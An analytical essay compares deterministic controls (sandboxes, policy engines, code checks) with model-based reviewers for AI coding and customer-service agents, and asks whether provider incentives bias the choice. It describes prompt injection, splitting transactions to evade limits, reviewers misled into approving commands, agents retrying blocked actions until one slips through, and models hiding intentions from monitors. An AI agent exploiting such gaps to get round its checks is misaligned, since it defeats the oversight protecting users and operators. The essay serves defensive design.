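# Do AI providers' commercial interests favour model judgment over deterministic controls?

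## Fixed rules, model judgment and the question of bias

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands on a computer, sending messages or paying refunds. An agent can do harm by mistake, or because somebody has planted instructions in a document it reads (prompt injection). The people who deploy agents therefore usually add a control that checks the model's proposed actions before they are carried out. Deterministic enforcement uses ordinary code or the operating system to allow or block actions, and it gives the same result for the same input, regardless of any model's output. Model judgment leaves that decision to an AI model that reads the context. Under human approval, the agent stops and shows a person an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse one action.

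In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began replacing approval prompts with model judgment in their coding agents. Both are providers, companies that sell access to AI models they have trained. In the same months, their own engineers wrote that a model's judgment comes with no guarantee. When a company that sells models also recommends them as the safeguard, people will naturally suspect that commercial interest influenced the recommendation. Testing that suspicion requires a clear account of what fixed rules and model judgment can each do.

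### One refund rule in three places

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent must not refund more than $50 without approval. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same rule as an example of the constraints businesses place on agents. The shop can put its rule in the prompt, give it to a second model, or write it into the refund tool.

If the rule that refunds above $50 require approval is only an instruction in the prompt, nothing outside the model checks that it is followed. Better models obey such instructions more often. On an airline-booking test, Hong and colleagues found that the share of runs that broke a checkable rule fell from 52 per cent with GPT-4o to 20 per cent with GPT-5, both now old models. Persistent customers can lead a model to break a rule. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a shop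 whose prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. When a simulated customer demanded the money on PayPal and threatened to complain, unrestricted agents, including one running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, broke the rule. Models can also break rules without such pressure. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that have handled similar refunds, each approved by a named manager, and then receive a request for an over-limit refund that has no approval.

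A second model can review each refund before the shop pays it. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of models that grade a retailer's refund agent, includes instructions like those such a reviewer might get: the agent must verify who the customer is, read the policy for the item, refund exactly the amount that the eligibility check authorised, and escalate if the customer is not eligible. Unlike a dollar limit, the reviewer can also take into account whether the customer's story fits the order. The shop can use past cases to estimate the reviewer's miss rate (the share of dangerous actions that a control lets through) and false alarm rate (the share of harmless actions that it blocks), but it cannot be sure that the reviewer will catch the next unapproved $400 refund.

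Model judgment is harder to predict than code, even when it is repeatable. The judges in *trajectory-judge* ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, settings that push a model to return the same answer to the same text. Anyone who reads a $50 limit knows what will happen to a refund of $51, but the only way to learn a model's verdict is to run the model, and a customer who rewords the request has produced a new input.

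In the tool's own code the rule becomes a precondition:

```
def refund(order, amount):
    if amount > 50 and not approvals.on_record(order, amount):
        raise Refused("needs approval")
    pay(order, amount)
```

The agent now cannot issue an unapproved refund of $51, whichever model runs it and however a customer argues. A policy engine, software that checks each proposed action against written rules outside the model, does the same job for many tools at once. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the defining property is that identical requests always get the same decision. One sample policy from AWS permits refunds below $200, and only for a user who has logged in with the role of refund agent. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access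 Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested a similar $500 ceiling with six models, and no refund above the ceiling went through. They work for the company that sells the design, and they tested a simulation of it, but a fixed rule in code should produce this result.

The guarantee holds only if the model cannot write to the approval record and every way of paying out money passes through the check. If the agent filled in the "approved" field itself, the shop would be trusting the model again. AWS makes the same distinction, taking the customer's status from a login credential that the model cannot alter but letting the model supply quantities. The model also supplies the amount in the refund tool, but this does no harm because the tool pays the same amount it checked. A refund limit does not restrict an agent that can issue store credit through another tool.

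Splitting a transaction can also get around a fixed limit. Three refunds of $40 each pass a $50 limit. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) describe a purchasing agent that makes three $90 purchases, each within its $100 limit, which together exceed a $250 daily cap. They argue that no improvement to a single-step check can catch this, because no single step contains the relevant fact. The same applies to a second model that sees one action at a time. Most of these researchers list a company, RunCtrl, as their affiliation, but the arithmetic does not depend on that.

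Code that keeps track of earlier actions can catch it. AWS's *Temporal policies* documents rules that keep a running total, or that require a matching approval within the past hour. Such rules are easier to get wrong. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 will all pass a $5,000 cap if the rule adds up completed transfers instead of requested ones. AWS also can't analyse these rules mathematically as it can simpler ones. The totals reset with each new session, and the caller chooses the session identifier. A shop would probably do better to add up refunds per order in its own ledger.

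Even a perfectly enforced limit does not check whether a refund is deserved, so a $45 refund to a customer who is owed nothing passes. The rule also requires approval, so even the clearest example of deterministic enforcement relies on a person's judgment. Code can guarantee that somebody approved the refund, but not that they read the request. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts presumably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone does not prove inattention, though it hardly suggests careful review.

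### What "clean up my branches" authorises

Some questions, such as what a user meant by a request, don't involve a number that a fixed rule could check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's incident log in which a user asked an agent to clean up old branches. Branches are parallel versions of code, kept either on a programmer's own machine (local) or on a shared server (remote). The agent listed the remote branches, matched their names against a pattern and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only the local ones.

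Code alone cannot determine whether a user wanted a deletion. The delete command is identical either way, so a rule based only on the command has to treat the two cases alike. A programmer can forbid remote deletion altogether, which prevents accidents but also obstructs users who intend to delete. Narrower rules could allow deletion only of branches whose work is already part of the main version, or keep a copy for a month. These limit the loss but still don't establish what the user meant. Hong and colleagues discuss a similar rewriting of a rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. The rule becomes enforceable if the tool stays locked until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This is cruder than what the business had in mind, and whether the certainty is worth it is an engineering decision.

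Anthropic uses a classifier, a model that labels proposed actions as allowed or blocked. Anthropic instructs it to treat everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not cover a batch delete. Deciding what a request covers means interpreting language, where a model has an advantage over code, but the classifier still makes mistakes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger correctly but misjudged consent, for example by accepting "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) as permission to overwrite the history of a shared project.

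Wang, Li and Tian (2026) go further in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They argue that some ambiguities arise because the user never gave the necessary information, which no model can produce, however capable it is. This seems right for the branches. A better model would guess better and know when to ask, but somebody would still have to answer its questions.

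### Deterministic and nearly unlimited

A fixed rule can be permissive. Coding agents let users write rules that approve certain commands automatically, and a common one allows every command that begins with the word "python". This rule is deterministic but gives almost no protection, because a Python program can delete files, read passwords or send data across the internet. In June 2026, by Anthropic's count, 43 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule of this type for Python or a similar language, and another 5 per cent allowed any command. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal users at OpenAI had the Python rule. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts the agent with its restrictions off.

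Other rules look like limits but restrict nothing. In an AWS example, a discount policy requires an order to be for at least 100 units or for fewer than 100, which every order satisfies. AWS's analysis software can flag this error. A harder case is a rule that is correct as written but allows too much. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a list of permitted internet addresses that worked as designed but still let an attacker take files out through Anthropic's own service.

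When Claude Code enters its automatic mode, it sets aside the broad rules for Python so that those commands go to the classifier. Anthropic has replaced a deterministic rule with model judgment here, which very probably makes the user safer. A sandbox, an environment in which the operating system limits the files and networks an agent can reach, is a much stronger fixed control. The same Python command can do only limited harm in a sandbox that has no network access and holds no passwords.

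Deployed systems mix all of these. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything runs without review, as do ordinary edits inside the project. A classifier reviews everything else. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts in a sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to a reviewing model. The model refused seven, three of which ended with a question to the user. OpenAI's configuration for its own staff makes the sandbox compulsory, blocks some internet destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

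A model can also help write the fixed rules. AWS lets an administrator describe a policy in plain English, has a model draft it in formal language, and checks the draft for contradictions. Enforcement is then deterministic, but whether the rule matches what the administrator intended still depends partly on the model that drafted it.

### Three claims in one suspicion

The suspicion about providers combines three claims: that they have moved towards model judgment, that fixed rules would have been safer in the uses concerned, and that commercial interest explains the move. Any of them could be true without the others. For example, a company might recommend a suitable control because it is profitable, or an unsuitable one by honest mistake.

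Product defaults, release notes and dated documentation can establish whether providers have moved toward model judgment. As a recent baseline, Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026 and found people in the security loop of every one. The record also has to show whether model judgment replaced a person or code, since the two changes are easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the reviewing model in Codex, describes a model replacing a person. The sandbox and its network and file limits stay the same, but the model now reviews requests to cross them.

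Judging which control is safer requires tests in which each faces the same actions, and incident reports that show how each fails outside a test. The agent's use also matters a great deal, because evidence from agents with narrow jobs does not transfer straightforwardly to coding agents. Hong and colleagues judged 74 per cent of the requirements they analysed to be enforceable by code, but these were for agents that handled airline bookings, a car's voice assistant or medical records. Among 55 safety benchmarks for general-purpose agents, including coding agents with a command line, they found none that stated checkable rules for the agent as a whole.

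Motive is the hardest to establish. Providers commonly bill by the token, the unit of text that models process, so they have an incentive to favour a reviewing model, which uses tokens, over an if-statement, which uses none. But they may favour model judgment for other reasons. Trębacz and colleagues offer the reason that users who tire of approval prompts switch to a mode with no restrictions. One way to tell these explanations apart would be to check whether advice varies with revenue, for instance between companies that profit from model checks and companies that do not. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on several plans for the classifier's tokens. That weakens the simplest commercial explanation, though an agent that runs for hours without interruption may use more of the model in other ways.

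### What counts as bias

Bias here means a departure from what an informed adviser with nothing to sell would recommend to the same customer for the same use. A provider that sells models can therefore recommend them without being biased. Such an adviser would surely recommend putting the $50 refund limit in the tool's code, and perhaps adding a model to assess whether the claim is genuine. A provider that recommended a model to enforce the limit and left out the code would depart from that advice. Recommending a model to interpret "clean up my branches" might not be biased if it ran in a sandbox, with the user consulted when the request was unclear. Omissions and default settings also count as advice, since many customers never change a default.

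Bad faith means giving advice that one believes to be worse for the customer, and a company can be biased without it. Engineers at a company that trains models will tend to think of a model first, test the models they have built, and sincerely prefer what they know. Both companies have published limitations of their own methods, which counts against bad faith. Trębacz and colleagues write that their method "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", and Anthropic states that protection in the model layer "can't stand alone". These statements don't establish whether the products and the advice around them favour models too heavily.

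The disinterested adviser is imaginary, and the real candidates for the role are imperfect. AWS, Skilder (the employer of Stettler and colleagues) and apparently RunCtrl have commercial reasons to favour fixed rules, so their enthusiasm for them deserves as much scepticism as a provider's enthusiasm for models. Hong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, come closer to being disinterested, but their funding came from the US National Science Foundation and an unrestricted gift from Google, which is itself a provider.

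## What coding agents allow by default

Until August 2026, Claude Code's default settings, as described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, required users to approve every file the agent wrote and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system, such as to run a program or delete a folder). To avoid repeated requests, users could save an "always allow" answer for a command, or start the agent with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag, which turned approval off.

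Anthropic's first big reduction in approval prompts came from deterministic enforcement, through a sandbox in which the agent can run commands without asking. InfoQ covered the new sandbox in *Anthropic Adds Sandboxing and Web Access to Claude Code* (November 2025). Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that automatic approval of sandboxed commands cut prompts by 84 per cent. However, users have to turn the sandbox on with `/sandbox`, and Anthropic does not offer it on native Windows.

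Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced model judgment in spring 2026. On 24 March, Anthropic released auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, as a research preview for Team subscribers. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in late April. In the first week of June, Anthropic let customers who use its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services opt in to auto mode, and from 10 July any Claude Code user could choose it (Anthropic, 2026).

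Users had to select auto mode themselves until 14 August, when Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions, unless the user had already picked another mode. Enterprise customers and people who pay by usage still started with manual approval. Anthropic's current documentation shows that by early October it had shipped a version in which auto mode is the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code, no longer limited to certain plans. On 22 October the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would get the same default within a week on the three subscriptions, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before the change reached their organisations.

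The change has also spread to agents that customers build. On 4 November, Anthropic (2026) changed a setup tool for its Managed Agents service so that a new agent's built-in tools get a policy labelled "Judge risky actions" by default. Customers can opt out by telling the setup tool to let the agent run without asking. Here the model seems to be an alternative to no check at all rather than a replacement for a person.

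OpenAI made a smaller change than Anthropic, adding an option rather than changing the default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in May 2026, Codex still sent approval requests to the user unless somebody changed a setting.

### How auto mode decides

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix a failing test and push the result, that is, send the changed code to the project's shared server. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives a fixed order for deciding what the agent may do along the way, in which the first matching step wins:

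1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks an action in every mode, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for the command `npm test`, lets it run.
2. Reading files and editing files inside the project folder go ahead without review, apart from a short list of protected files that includes Claude Code's own configuration.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, requests to websites and the starting of further agents.
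4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent, which looks for another way.

In the example, the agent can read the test and edit the code under the second step, then run `npm test` under the first. If it writes a Python script, the script goes to the classifier, because auto mode sets aside broad rules for running Python, a project's packaged scripts or other agents. The push also goes to the classifier, which by default permits pushes to the project's own server. If the agent tries to push to a new server address it has added, the classifier should block the push unless the user named that server.

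The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no in a single token, under instructions to block when in doubt. The second stage runs only if the first flags the action, and here the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic ran both stages over 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions. The first stage alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5 per cent. Adding the second cut this to 0.4 per cent but let through more of the dangerous actions.

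Anthropic deliberately shows the classifier only the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions. It withholds the agent's explanations and the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, so the agent can't argue for approval and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. A separate probe scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if something looks like prompt injection. Without the file and web contents, however, the classifier can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the agent may have looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic also tried showing the classifier only the agent's actions, which gave the lowest miss rate but blocked things users had plainly requested.

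Anthropic writes the default list of actions to block in English, and a model interprets it. By September 2026 the list covered dozens of actions, including production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, and disabling a test that guards a security feature. Anthropic calls some entries "hard denies", which the user's consent can't override. For instance, the classifier should never approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants this done has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A hard deny is still not deterministic enforcement, because a model decides whether a particular command amounts to sending passwords out.

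Limits that users state in conversation also call for caution. If a user types "don't push", the classifier treats this as a reason to block pushes, but it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation at each check. When Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space, the message can be lost, and the limit then no longer applies. A deny rule is stored in a settings file, so condensing the conversation does not remove it.

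A model seems unnecessary for deciding whether to run `rm -rf ~`, which deletes everything in the user's home folder. According to the September documentation, Claude Code always asked a person about this command in the mode that skips nearly every other check, and always refused it in a mode intended for unattended scripts. In auto mode, the classifier decided. The classifier would very probably block the command, but hardly anybody wants an agent to run it, so a fixed refusal would inconvenience almost no one. Claude Code already refuses some comparable deletions outright in PowerShell, the Windows command language.

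Elsewhere, Claude Code sensibly combines deterministic checks with model judgment. Before a command that might discard uncommitted changes, its code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. Before a push, it looks up whether the destination is public.

Anthropic maintains the default list, so an update can change what is blocked without any action by the user. In March the list blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch. From version 2.1.211 the classifier allows them, unless the content breaks another rule or the branch's name marks it as a deployment target. Most of the other documented changes made the list longer. Anthropic has also kept adding fixed rules. One setting from 30 October stops the agent's file-editing tools from writing outside the project's folders in any mode, but users have to turn it on.

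After repeated refusals, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and approving the next prompt resumes auto mode. In an unattended run, there is nobody to ask. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end such a run, and described the limit on refusals as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want. By September, Anthropic had changed the documentation to state that the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. The classifier still checks each later attempt, but an agent that makes many attempts has more chances to find one that the classifier misses.

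### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

On a user's own machine, the Codex sandbox normally lets the agent edit files and run commands in the project folder, with no network access. The agent must ask permission for anything more, such as downloading a package or changing a file elsewhere, and Auto-review answers most of these requests in the user's place.

The reviewer grades each request by risk. Under OpenAI's policy, low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead, high-risk ones need enough evidence that the user authorised them, and critical ones are not allowed. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. Claude Code also denies an action when its classifier returns no usable verdict.

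OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite choices about what information to give the reviewing model. OpenAI's reviewer gets the agent's visible messages and relevant tool output, and it can make read-only checks, so it could find out where "job abc123" came from. But it is also exposed to anything an attacker has planted in the tool output. Anthropic's classifier did worse on a test of overeager actions when given the same kinds of material, though this might not hold for another company's model with different instructions.

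In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, neither a person nor a model reviewed the 9,280 actions that stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The reviewer refused seven of these, and after four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue without asking. The user was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720, a 240-fold reduction, which fits the company's statement that Auto-review stops for a person roughly 200 times less often.

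These numbers measure workload rather than safety, since they don't include how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes or how many of the seven refusals were necessary. Trębacz and colleagues also note that the ratios depend on how the sandbox is configured. Still, even in a product known for model review, the sandbox, a deterministic control, handled about thirteen actions for every one that reached the model.

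In Codex, a user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then assesses the retry, taking the user's approval into account, but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews. In Claude Code, a user can retry a blocked action with manual approval.

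### With and without a sandbox

Both products can replace a human reviewer with a model, but the consequences of a mistake depend heavily on whether the agent runs in a sandbox. If the agent writes a Python script to tidy some data, Codex runs it without review because the sandbox limits the harm it can do. In Claude Code's auto mode with no sandbox, the classifier reviews the script first. If the classifier wrongly approves it, the script runs with the user's own access, which may include saved passwords, other projects and the company's servers.

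Auto-review can make equally serious mistakes, because an action it approves runs outside the sandbox. But it can make them only on the 720 actions that needed to leave the sandbox. Without a sandbox, the classifier has to judge nearly every shell command that no narrow rule covers.

A sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it. A Codex agent can delete a folder of unsaved work in the project without crossing the sandbox's boundary, so Auto-review never checks the deletion. Claude Code's classifier has instructions to block irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. It might miss some of these deletions, but a rule about which folders an agent may write to won't catch any of them. An adviser with no commercial interest would therefore probably recommend using both a sandbox and a classifier.

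Claude Code users can turn on both the sandbox and auto mode, and the classifier then decides whether to approve the sandbox's requests for network access. This comes close to OpenAI's design. They can also keep manual approval but let sandboxed commands run automatically, which reduces prompts without a classifier. Neither combination is the default. In the March preview, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. By September, it listed "None" as the isolation auto mode needs in its table of common setups, and added that a sandbox or container provides extra protection.

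Anthropic explains leaving the sandbox off by saying that sandboxes are safe but take a lot of upkeep. Each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. This is a real drawback, since programmers often download packages. The built-in sandbox also covers only shell commands, and Anthropic does not consider it sufficient by itself for fully unattended work. Codex shows, however, that a coding agent can start in a sandbox and send only the exceptions to a reviewer. OpenAI sells models too, so a general interest in selling them can't by itself explain Anthropic's choice. Convenience could explain it, as could a narrower commercial interest in making the product easy to adopt.

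### Google, Microsoft and a survey from April

A change at two companies isn't necessarily an industry-wide shift. An April survey by Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, covered the public documentation of 21 agent systems, 59 academic papers and 26 security add-ons, and sorted the protections into five categories. Sixteen of the 21 systems let people set boundaries on what the agent can reach, fifteen asked for approval during the work, and fourteen let people write rules. None asked people to label data or tools as trusted or untrusted, and none used "intent anchoring", which checks the agent's actions against the user's ordinary request without further input from the user.

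Google's and Microsoft's coding agents fitted this pattern. Google's Gemini CLI started with restrictive settings, enforced written rules with a deterministic engine that could distinguish between values within a single command, and asked the user before widening the agent's permissions. Copilot CLI, from Microsoft-owned GitHub, asked users which folders to trust and let them allow or deny particular tools, but it also had a "YOLO" mode that skipped approvals. GitHub Copilot's agent mode automatically approved actions inside a sandbox and asked the user before acting outside it, much as Codex did before Auto-review. These entries date from April, so either company may since have followed Anthropic and OpenAI.

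An appendix to the survey compares how reliably written rules constrain an agent. Rules are weakest when they are only text that the agent's own model reads. Five of the fourteen sets of rules in production relied on this, including Claude Code's project instructions. Having a second model check the agent's work is somewhat more reliable, but Wang and colleagues found only one production system that did so, CrewAI, a toolkit for building groups of agents. Deterministic engines are more reliable still, and Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI each had one for at least some rules. The researchers rate enforcement by the operating system as the most reliable.

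The finding that nobody had deployed intent anchoring was out of date almost at once. Auto mode, in preview since 24 March, compares actions with what the user asked for, and Auto-review, released in late April, also considers the user's intent. The survey describes Claude Code's prompts, rules and sandbox but not auto mode. One could classify both products as runtime approval with a model as the approver, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two categories overlap. Either way, their statement that no deployed system trusts a model alone to judge whether an action is safe no longer holds for the actions these reviewers approve. People still write rules, answer occasional prompts and supply the request that the model interprets.

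Wang and colleagues also concluded from the zero that independent teams had converged on human participation because it was more reliable. They called the 21 systems a natural experiment. The releases of that spring undercut this argument, because if adoption by leading companies is evidence of reliability, it now supports model judgment as well. More plausibly, adoption shows what companies find practical and what their customers will accept.

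The survey offers two untested guesses about why intent anchoring had not moved beyond research: users see no value in a safeguard they don't notice, and they resent refusals with no obvious cause. Auto mode and Auto-review avoid both problems. Customers notice immediately that the prompts have gone, and after a refusal the agent often finds another approach without interrupting them.

### Who was still reading the prompts?

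Anthropic and OpenAI both justify the change by citing approval fatigue, the tendency of people who see many approval prompts to stop reading them. Anthropic reported that users approved roughly 93 per cent of prompts in the spring and 97 per cent in August. The two figures may cover different users, so the rise doesn't show that people became less careful. In the August data, users rejected 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, against 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. This suggests that people engage with a question when it is worth their time. But users may reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, so the gap doesn't measure how many risky commands they approve without scrutiny.

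Better evidence comes from what users did to avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks off. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June, about half of command-line users had their own rules allowing some commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same habits among Codex users. Wang and colleagues found that most products let permissions grow during a session but not shrink, and that none gave users an overview of that growth.

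So the manual approval that auto mode replaced was often much weaker than its name suggests. Safety was only one motive for the change. Trębacz and colleagues complain that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes for permission to contact google.com, and Anthropic writes that auto mode makes it more practical to leave its newer models running for hours. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions, which has more to do with speed than with fatigue.

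The best argument for auto mode is the sessions that began with checks off, because the classifier gives them a check they otherwise lack. But making auto mode the default does little for those sessions. Anyone who starts Claude Code with the flag that skips permissions still skips them, and anyone who has saved a different starting mode keeps it, after at most a one-time invitation to switch. The new default mainly affects people who had never chosen a mode, whom Claude Code was still asking for permission.

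In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who skipped permissions but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action. It intended the mode for the first group, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the trouble. Five months later it made auto mode the default for both groups, arguing that the typical user isn't a careful reviewer. Its main direct evidence for this is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, so the case for moving careful reviewers to auto mode depends largely on how closely those testers resemble people working on their own projects.

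## What providers and other advisers recommend in writing

In May 2026, Anthropic's engineers published *How we contain Claude across products*, which tells people who build agents to start with the environment (sandboxes, virtual machines and limits on network access) before steering the model's behaviour. The advice differs in emphasis from Anthropic's decision three months later to make auto mode the default on three of its subscriptions.

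The providers' engineering papers don't fit the simplest theory of biased advice. That theory predicts that each company will recommend the kind of control it sells, so companies that sell models would put model judgment first and companies that sell policy engines would put fixed rules first. Advisers with no product to sell, such as national cybersecurity agencies, give a rough idea of what disinterested advice looks like.

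### Providers that put the boundary first

Anthropic argues that classifiers, instructions and training affect what an agent tends to do, while a sandbox limits what it can do. An agent can't leak passwords that never enter the sandbox, whether a careless user, the model itself or an attacker would have caused the leak. Anthropic also writes in its guide to deploying agents that if a malicious file contains instructions to send customer data to an outside server, network controls can block the request.

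The containment paper also advises builders to match the boundary to the user. A programmer can judge whether a shell command is safe, but most office workers can't. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, therefore runs its code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) that can access only the folders the user has chosen. Anthropic recommends established isolation software over home-made components because the parts that failed were its own additions. It earns nothing directly from this advice and has released the code for Claude Code's sandbox for anyone to use.

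OpenAI's paper promotes a reviewing model, but Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security" and that testers had misled it into approving commands. They don't expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees in future either. They also don't offer Auto-review as protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

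But their long-term aim is an agent trusted with the same permissions as an employee, which a footnote suggests could come as soon as late 2026. This implies relying more on the model, though not necessarily abandoning the sandbox, since employees work under fixed limits too.

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes two layers of defence. The first is a policy engine, which might block any purchase over $500 and ask the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. The second consists of models that look for attacks or assess the agent's plan, which "cannot provide absolute guarantees". The policy engine's rules are hard to write for a large range of actions and often miss the context. For example, an agent that reads a document and then sends an email may be delivering a summary or stealing the contents. Díaz and colleagues conclude that neither layer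 is enough alone. Google Cloud gives its customers the same two layers in the same order.

One of Google's recommendations would usually require both deterministic controls and model judgment. Díaz and colleagues want an agent's permissions to change with the user's current purpose, so that the agent can't, for example, delete files during a creative writing task. Code can enforce that restriction, but a model will usually have to work out what the task is when the request is in ordinary language.

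### Companies that sell rules

Amazon's advice partly fits the prediction. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* summarises the company's response to a January 2026 request from NIST, the US standards agency, for views on securing agents. It treats deterministic controls outside the agent as the starting point, and AWS sells such controls. But it also suggests that specialised agents might eventually replace some of these fixed limits, because they could make better decisions than people managing complicated rules. A company that sold only a policy engine would be unlikely to suggest this. AWS also sells access to models and a classifier-based filter, so it would make money either way.

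AWS's commercial interest is easier to see in its argument against a free alternative. In its article on the policy language Cedar, AWS accepts that checks written into each tool are more robust than instructions to the model. But it recommends a central gateway, which it sells, because separate checks become hard to audit and manage at scale. That difficulty is real for a company with hundreds of tools. A shop with one refund tool needs only an `if` statement, and AWS doesn't say in the article when the gateway becomes worth paying for.

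AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* labels each control for coding agents as deterministic, non-deterministic or human, and recommends starting with written specifications and "steering" documents. Steering documents give the agent's model security rules in plain English. Wang and colleagues rated this the weakest way to constrain an agent. AWS acknowledges that steering guarantees nothing, and pairs it with automatic scans that stop unsafe code from being merged.

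AWS sells policy engines but recommends text for the model to read as the first step, which seems to contradict the prediction. However, AWS also sells Kiro, a coding tool with built-in support for steering documents and specifications. If a company sells enough products, almost any approach it recommends will match one of them.

The same article advises having a different model review code from the one that wrote it, since two sessions of one model can miss the same errors. Providers have a reason not to give this advice, because the second model may be a competitor's. AWS sells access to other companies' models, so it loses nothing by giving it.

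Microsoft, which also sells both kinds of control, ranks them differently in different documents. Microsoft (2025) prefers deterministic defences for their "hard guarantees", but adds that they aren't always possible, since nobody knows how to detect prompt injection deterministically. The company tries to design systems so that a successful injection does no harm. For example, after a researcher showed that a chatbot could leak data through the web address of an image, Microsoft blocked that route in code.

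Microsoft's guidance page *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists ten measures. The first is Prompt Shields, a classifier that Microsoft sells, and the eighth is giving agents only the privileges they need. The list may follow the stages of an attack, from input to action, so its order is weak evidence of what Microsoft considers most important.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a free standard for checking agents' actions, gives the policy engine the final decision and uses classifiers and judging models only to supply evidence. This is a sensible division of labour, but it doesn't make the whole system deterministic. A rule can block every email labelled suspicious, but the model that applies the labels may get some wrong.

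Smaller firms that sell rule-based controls have the opposite interest to the providers. WorkOS's *Why deterministic policies break down for AI agents* (2026) argues, despite its title, that most cases which seem to need judgment actually need better data. For example, if an agent may delete a document only when it belongs to the person the agent is working for, code can look up the owner. WorkOS, which sells authorisation software, admits that some cases still need judgment, such as a request whose meaning is unclear or a combination of actions that nobody foresaw. PolicyLayer similarly concedes of its own rules that "you can’t catch novel attacks you didn’t write rules for."

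Nader Mikhail, chief executive of the workflow company Elementum, makes the most direct accusation against AI sellers. In *We Don't Sell Tokens*, Mikhail writes that companies paid by the token won't prioritise governance, efficiency or determinism, because all three reduce their revenue. Mikhail gives no figures, and Elementum's sales pitch is that most steps in a business process don't need a model.

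These companies' concessions deserve more weight than their main claims, because a concession works against the seller's interests. PolicyLayer's remark about novel attacks and OpenAI's remark about guarantees are therefore both fairly good evidence.

### Agencies with nothing to sell

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre agrees with the providers' engineers about the order. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat whatever is typed strictly as data. A language model doesn't separate data from instructions, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

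David C therefore advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do. One simple rule is to reduce a model's privileges to those of the person whose material it is reading. An agent that reads email from strangers would then have no tools that its owner wouldn't give to a stranger. Techniques that make injection harder, such as marking outside text as data, are still worth using, but David C tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it.

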